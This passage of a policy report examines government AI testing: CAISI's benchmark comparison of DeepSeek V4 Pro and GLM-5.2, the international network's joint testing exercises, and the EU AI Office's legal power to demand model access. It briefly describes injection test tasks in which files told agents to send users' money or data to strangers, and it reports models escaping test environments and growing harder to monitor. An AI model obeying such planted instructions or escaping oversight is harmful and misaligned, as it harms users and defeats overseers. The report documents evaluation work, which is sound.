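| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private set) | 79 | – | 63 | 46 |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100 | 90 | 92 | 97 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 93 | 95 | 96 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99 | 92 | 94 | 96 |
| All | Overall score | 1260 | 749 | 999 | 800 |

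The overall score comes from item response theory, a method psychologists developed for exams. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes the model solves the task with probability 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(θ − δ)</sup>). CAISI fitted these values to results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks, then converted the abilities to the points scale it later used for GLM-5.2. If DeepSeek V4 Pro solves a task half the time, Opus 4.6 should solve it about 75 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 about 93 per cent.

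CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. DeepSeek itself reported that the model was level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old.

The choice of tests explains much of this disagreement. On six of the nine benchmarks, DeepSeek V4 Pro was within five points of Opus 4.6 or ahead of it. It trailed by 14 to 17 points on the other three, CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. A critic could attribute the eight-month gap to these three tests. CAISI says it committed to the full set of benchmarks before seeing the results. It also kept PortBench private, and the ARC Prize Foundation restricts access to the ARC-AGI-2 tasks, so DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained on either. The mathematics tests could show little difference between the models because all four scored at least 90 per cent.

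CAISI's method has some other weaknesses:

- CAISI gave each subject equal weight, so a single set of puzzles determined DeepSeek V4 Pro's result for a whole subject, abstract reasoning. Its hacking score was also an estimate from a subset of the tasks.
- On PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond, the model worked as an agent with a fixed allowance of tokens. CAISI used the same agent software and allowance for every model, which is fair in one sense, but the software may suit some models better than others. CAISI acknowledges that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified, another agent test, tend to be lower than other evaluators'.
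- To rule out errors in its setup, CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's reported score on GPQA-Diamond. This is a multiple-choice test, so it would not reveal a fault in how the model called tools, like the one that troubled the early version of o1.
- CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, but compared costs only on tasks that both models solved. The comparison leaves out what each model spent on its failures.

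A single figure for the lag also omits differences between subjects. GLM-5.2's lag was six months overall but four months when CAISI looked at cyber security alone. Some experts thought models like Kimi K3 put China only three to six months behind, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2026).

These weaknesses cast more doubt on the size of the gap than on what the work shows about CAISI. In late 2024, all of the American institute's published test suites had been developed by others. By July 2026, CAISI had developed eight of the twelve test sets it used on GLM-5.2, although it took many of the questions from student competitions and a university's hacking platform. It kept four of the eight private.

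### The network's joint testing exercises

Ten governments or government bodies belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES): Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and took its current name in late 2025. It has published three joint exercises.

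| Exercise | Participants | Models | Tests | Who ran the models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | US, UK and Singapore, with advice from other members | Llama 3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading comprehension, and general knowledge in 14 languages | US, UK, Singapore |
| Languages, February 2025 | All ten members | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 27B | Harmful requests in ten languages; hacking tasks | Singapore, UK, Japan, Australia |
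| Agents, July 2025 | All except the US | One closed and one open-weight model, both unnamed, for the leakage and fraud tasks | Data leakage and fraud in nine languages; hacking tasks | Singapore, UK, France, South Korea, Australia, EU |

In the pilot, the three institutes gave the same model the same mathematics problems and got different scores. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports that Singapore's first score was 89.9 per cent, compared with 96.4 for the American institute. The institutes exchanged code and logs and read the transcripts together. They found that their software extracted answers from the model's text differently and allowed the model different lengths of reasoning. After they corrected for these differences, Singapore's score was 96.2.

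The institutes deliberately used different prompts on the reading test. The model scored 73.3 with the British institute's basic instructions. The American institute spent extra time on its prompts and asked the model to reason step by step, and the model scored 82.7. Prompting alone therefore produced a gap about as large as the one between o1 and its best predecessors on Cybench.

For the language exercise, the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts about subjects such as privacy and violent crime. Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages, and an AI model graded the answers. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that Japan and Australia also ran the Japanese and Mandarin tests on their own systems to find out whether the computing environment changed the results. The models' safeguards were usually slightly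 weaker in other languages than in English.

Each institute then checked the AI grader's decisions in the languages its staff knew. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) note in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* that the grader disagreed with human reviewers on 18.9 per cent of the Japanese answers and 15 per cent of the Telugu ones. An institute without speakers of those languages could not have detected these disagreements.

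The British institute led the hacking part of the language exercise. It ran Mistral Large on Cybench and on an internal French benchmark of 13,000 prompts, with ten attempts at each, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). Other members helped analyse the logs. This time all the members had agreed on prompts and software in advance, so they avoided the debugging that the pilot had required.

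*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists 158 tasks on data leakage and fraud used in the agent exercise. In some, the user asked for something criminal, such as finding a fake passport. In others, the request was innocent, but a file the agent had to read contained an instruction to send the user's money or private data to a stranger. The tools were simulated, so the agent's actions could do no harm in the real world.

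Singapore ran the main tests, while France and South Korea tried variations. The UK led the separate hacking part. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) describes the EU's AI Office as one of three members that ran those tests. AI graders were less reliable on agents than they had been on single answers. Adan and colleagues report that the graders disagreed with human reviewers in 15 to 41 per cent of cases, depending on the grader, and that disagreement was most common in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

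Adan and colleagues found no later exercise by the whole network up to October 2026. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes a smaller one run by Singapore and South Korea. It covered 12 routine office tasks, such as setting up a new employee, in which an agent might pass on private information even without an attacker. The full network met in Seoul in July and completed its first guidance on good testing practice, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

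### What taking part proves

Adan and colleagues read the published reports and recorded what each member did. In the table below, a member that led one part of an exercise counts as leading it.

| Member | Exercises with a recorded role | Led | Ran models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United States | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Japan | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Australia | 2 | 0 | 2 |
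| France | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| South Korea | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| EU AI Office | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Canada | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Kenya | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Eight members have a recorded role in two exercises, including Australia, which ran models in both, and Canada, which ran models in neither. A count of exercises would rate these two countries equally. The official descriptions are no more precise than a count. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) lists Japan as one of the leaders of the agent exercise, but Adan and colleagues record the Japanese institute as doing only translation, checking and analysis.

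A low count does not prove that an institute is weak. Canada may have chosen to focus on Cantonese and Farsi, and the published reports may leave out some of the smaller members' work. The United States has the same figures as Japan and did not take part in the agent exercise, but CAISI was looking for flaws in ChatGPT Agent at about that time.

An institute that runs a shared protocol on an available model shows that it has staff who can operate the software and enough computing power to run the tests. For a state without access agreements, this may be the only public evidence of capacity. But it doesn't show that the institute could get access to an unreleased model, or that it has any tests of its own. Norland's four engineers could probably have run a shared protocol in their first year, and they could have joined an exercise by translating prompts, which requires even less capacity.

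Designing a test reveals more about an institute's capacity than some other contributions do, because the institute has to decide what could go wrong and how to recognise it. France supplied its hacking benchmark. Kenya wrote ten tasks about fraud, including phishing and impersonation, and the simulated tools those tasks needed, but Singapore ran them and supplied the scoring method. Kenya showed that it could turn local risks into test tasks, but there is no public evidence that it could have run them alone.

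Reproducing another institute's result is also good evidence, especially if the second team writes its own code. Two teams that share a program also share its faults, so their scores can agree even when both are wrong. Japan and Australia used the same test settings as Singapore, so their runs could reveal a problem with the computing environment but not a badly designed test.

Finding an error may be the best evidence of testing capacity, since it requires staff who read transcripts instead of only collecting scores. The pilot's mathematics test is the clearest example in the three exercises. But the institutes found the cause together and do not say who noticed it first, so the discovery is evidence more about the group than about any one member.

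Adan and colleagues recommend that each participant in a joint exercise receive direct access to the model, lead at least one part of the work and be free to publish separately. They propose this to make the smaller institutes more independent. It would also make joint reports a better indicator of testing capacity, because readers could see what each institute did by itself.

### From open models to closed ones

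CAISI could take as long as it needed to test GLM-5.2, but the model was already public, and Z.ai could not recall existing copies. Testing a model before release requires the developer's cooperation, but the developer can still delay or change the model if the test reveals a flaw.

Even CAISI's tests of Chinese models depended partly on American companies. To measure how far GLM-5.2 lagged behind American models in hacking, CAISI needed its reduced-safeguard versions of those models. With full safeguards, the American models would probably have refused or failed some tasks, making GLM-5.2's lag look smaller than it was.

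The skills, software and private tests would work equally well on a closed model, so an institute that tests open-weight models competently could start on the day it received access. But it may also need harder tests, because a suite that is difficult enough for the strongest open-weight model may be too easy to show what the next closed model can do. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average on "The Last Ones", more than eleven steps behind the best American models. On the 41 browser flaws, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, the ability to run any code on the target, whereas the best American models did so on 20 on average.

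## The European Union's legal right to test models

The European Union has a legal right to test closed models without the developer's consent, which the United States and Britain depend on. Under the 2024 AI Act, the European Commission, the EU's executive, can demand access to a model and fine a developer that refuses. Its AI Office does this work, and the power has applied since 2 August 2026. The Commission needs no access agreement to use this power, so a count of agreements would leave it out.

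### What the Commission can demand

The right covers general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can do a wide range of tasks, such as those behind the main chatbots. The current text of the law, in the European Commission's *Article 92*, allows evaluations on two grounds. The AI Office can test a model to check whether its developer is obeying the Act, but only if the information it has already requested under Article 91 is insufficient. It can also test the most advanced models, without requesting information first, to investigate systemic risks, the Act's term for large-scale dangers such as help with biological weapons.

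A scientific panel of independent experts can prompt the second kind of evaluation by sending the AI Office a "qualified alert". The panel adopts alerts by simple majority, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The AI Office can also start an evaluation without an alert. In either case, it must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

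The Commission can ask for access to a model through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Its request must state the legal basis, the reasons, a deadline and the possible fines. Before asking, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal tests and safeguards. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to test the model.

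The maximum fine for refusing access is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (Help Net Security, 2026) gives the same ceiling for breaches of the Act's transparency rules. In extreme cases, the Commission could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", its spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

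### How deep the access can go

Source code alone would tell a tester little, because most of what a model has learned is in its weights. Article 92 does not mention weights, but the more detailed rules do. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which came into force on 10 August, lets the Commission request:

- the model's weights and source code, and the infrastructure that runs the model
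- the means to inspect and change the state of the system while a tester is using it
- any level of access that the developer gives its own employees, and possibly more
- a minimum speed and throughput, so that the developer can't comply by offering an account too slow for a proper test
- the switching off of any logs that would show the developer what the Commission was testing

On paper, this access is deeper than any that American or British testers are known to have had, and it covers all six levels described earlier. The right to have logging switched off matters because a developer that sees the test questions could train its next model to answer them well.

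However, the access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". A developer could argue that the Commission does not need the weights to test a content filter, and that dispute might delay testing by weeks.

### Whether the right applies before release

It is uncertain whether the Commission can demand access to a model before its release, which is when the most important tests in the other cases took place. The AI Act exempts research and testing that developers do before they put a model on the market. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers think this exemption puts developers' testing outside the Act's scope. If they are right, a developer could legally refuse to hand over an unreleased model.

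The implementing regulation gives some support to the opposite view, that the Act can apply before release. In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures, including stopping a developer from making a model available on the market, if it finds prima facie (on first examination) that the developer has broken the Act. This power would be of little use if the Act never applied before release, but it could also refer to a model that is already on the market in one form and about to appear in another. An implementing regulation cannot widen the law it implements, so a court might have to decide.

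The EU's legal right to test models has a related gap for models that are not available in Europe. Anthropic first supplied Mythos 5.1 only to American partners, and a model that nobody in the EU can obtain is probably not on the EU market. Cornelißen notes that the Commission would not say which versions of the developers' models were available in the EU.

### The people who would do the testing

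In June 2026, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff were working on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. This is more than CAISI's estimated 17 to 33 paid staff but well below the 100 or more technical staff at UK AISI. The comparison is rough, because some of the 40 probably write guidance or read companies' safety documents rather than run tests.

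The AI Office can also draw on its lead scientific adviser and on the scientific panel, which has 60 members. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* names the adviser as Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist. The panel's members serve in a personal capacity and most presumably have other jobs, so the panel adds less testing capacity than 60 full-time testers would.

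Under the implementing regulation, the Commission can bring in outside evaluators by appointing panel members directly, publishing a call for experts, keeping a standing list of those who qualify, or using the EU's ordinary procurement rules. It must consider whether a candidate has had a contract with any AI provider in at least the previous 12 months. This protects independence but could count against some of the most experienced people. METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, for example, agreed in November to work inside OpenAI. The regulation does not ban people with such contracts, so the effect on them largely depends on how strictly the Commission applies the rule.

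For closed models, the rule on speed and throughput moves part of the computing cost to the developer, though the AI Office would still have to run its own test environments.

The AI Office has some practical experience as one of the members that ran hacking tests in the international network's 2025 exercise on agents. On 27 November 2026, it was still working out how to do the deepest kind of evaluation, and it invited experts to a workshop on "embedded" evaluators, outsiders with employee-like access to a developer. In its *Call for participants*, the European Commission asks how long such evaluators should stay, what they should see, and when a developer may delay or redact their reports. The workshop is due in January 2027, five months after the Commission gained the right to request employee-level access.

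Some critics think access will not be enough even with the right staff. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that developers still decide for themselves what "safe" means, which evaluation counts as conclusive and when to stop testing, and do not have to disclose these as decisions. The paper proposes a public list of such choices that every developer would have to fill in. An evaluator with full access could work out some of these choices from internal documents, but a common list would make it easier to compare companies.

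### The first requests for information

The AI Office first used its new powers in late August, when it sent formal requests for information to AI companies. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the requests to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. The earlier date is more likely because Mätzler's firm represents AI providers and 29 August was a Saturday.

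The Commission sent one set of requests to developers of some of the most advanced models, seeking information about security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. It sent another set to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen, who is responsible for technology, said the security requests did not go to every provider because some were already in close contact with the Commission.

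The requests are probably legally binding, as Mondaq says, even though Mätzler reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". A "simple" request carries no duty to reply for certain other AI systems, but these requests concern general-purpose models. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that providers of such models face fines if they fail to respond or give misleading answers.

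OpenAI and Anthropic had already given the AI Office documents voluntarily. The office found these documents insufficient and then sent its formal requests, according to a Euronews report that Constantin relays but did not verify. If the report is accurate, the office's legal power let it press for information that the companies had not given voluntarily.

The AI Office was still analysing the companies' replies when Virkkunen spoke to reporters on 9 November, 77 days after 24 August. At the pace UK AISI estimated in May, AI cyber ability would have grown by about 45 per cent over those 77 days.

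On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the incidents in which their models had escaped from test environments, including how many there had been and which had affected Europe. The companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but Virkkunen admitted that the Commission had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). The Commission also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

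Euronews described the Commission as "investigating" the two companies, but Virkkunen said that the first steps are always requests for information and that the Commission could also open investigations. This suggests that no formal investigation had begun.

The Commission does not appear to have announced an Article 92 evaluation by early December. The scientific panel was still discussing the scope of its initial work on evaluations when it met on 23 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. An evaluation could be under way in secret, but the AI Office had neither judged the August replies insufficient nor finished hearing back on the November questions, the two steps that would most naturally lead to one.

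### Access to the leading models of 2026

No leading model of 2026 is publicly known to have reached the AI Office before its release. In April, the AI Office would not say whether it had access to Mythos Preview, which UK AISI had already tested. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reports that Politico spoke to officials at eight national cyber security agencies in Europe. Only Germany's agency confirmed that it was in talks with Anthropic, and it had not been able to test the model.

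In May OpenAI offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber without being asked, while four or five meetings with Anthropic had not led to access. Regnier avoided a journalist's question about whether the Commission had requested Mythos, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

In late May, Anthropic proposed giving model access to ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency, which is separate from the AI Office. They negotiated for months over the type and scope of access, and American restrictions on foreign use complicated the talks. ENISA had Mythos 5 by 10 September, three months after selected partners received it, but did not get the newer Mythos 5.1. In Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026), Regnier attributes the result to "constructive engagement" with the company.

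ENISA also received GPT-6 Astra about a week after its launch. ENISA's access seems to have been voluntary. Gouin-Peyrot (2026), in *L'agence de cybersécurité européenne teste les "dangereux" Claude Mythos 5*, treats it as an application of the AI Act, but neither Regnier's statement nor any known decision supports this. Gouin-Peyrot also writes that the EU wanted to improve its own security, so ENISA may have been using the models more to find weaknesses in European systems, as Anthropic's commercial partners do, than to evaluate the models.

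The legal power may still have helped. ENISA got access to Mythos 5 less than six weeks after Article 92 took effect, and Anthropic may have offered one agency limited access to avoid a formal demand from another. But the White House had eased its restrictions over the summer, which would explain the timing equally well.

### The legal and voluntary routes compared

The table sets the EU's legal right beside the American and British agreements, using the terms of the coding sheet.

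| Term | Article 92 | Voluntary agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | Any provider of a general-purpose model that falls under the Act | Only developers that agree |
| Bindingness | Fines for refusal | Apparently no penalty for refusal |
| Trigger | The Commission decides, on one of two legal grounds | The developer usually has a say |
| Timing | The Commission sets a deadline; access before release is disputed | Often before release |
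| Depth | Up to employee-level access and weights, if appropriate | Whatever the developer offers |
| Publication | Not mentioned in Article 92; business secrets are protected | Mostly undisclosed |
| Termination | The developer cannot withdraw | The developer can stop cooperating |

The Commission's terms are stronger in most rows, and far more of them are public. The exception is timing, since UK AISI has had access to at least eight models before release through voluntary agreements. But that took more than two years, and the Commission had held its powers for only four months.

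Voluntary work can also be more cooperative, as UK AISI's work with OpenAI was in 2025. A developer facing a possible fine must supply what the Commission requests, but it has less reason to volunteer a known weakness or let an engineer speak without a lawyer. The legal route is more useful when cooperation has failed, such as when a developer refuses a second round of tests after a bad result. The two routes can be combined, since Article 92 does not stop a developer from offering early access, and the optional dialogue encourages it.

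A developer cannot withdraw the Commission's right to test models, but the US government might still be able to block its use, just as it might have overridden a British access law. An American company might well see a fine of 3 per cent of turnover as a smaller risk than defying the White House.

The Commission can demand access that neither CAISI nor UK AISI can compel, and in some cases it can stop a sale. A count of agreements does not measure these powers, so it would rank the Commission level with a government that has no power over developers. Someone who read only the regulation, however, could wrongly assume that the AI Office routinely examines weights. If Norland had passed the same law in its first year, its four engineers could have demanded the weights of every model on its market but would have had little idea how to examine them. The AI Office is much better staffed than that,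 but an open letter to EU leaders in November, which Uuk summarises, still urged the Union to build the capacity to check developers' claims about computing power and test results. The signatories, who included the computer scientist Stuart Russell, pointed out that the Act's most demanding duties depend largely on what developers declare about themselves.
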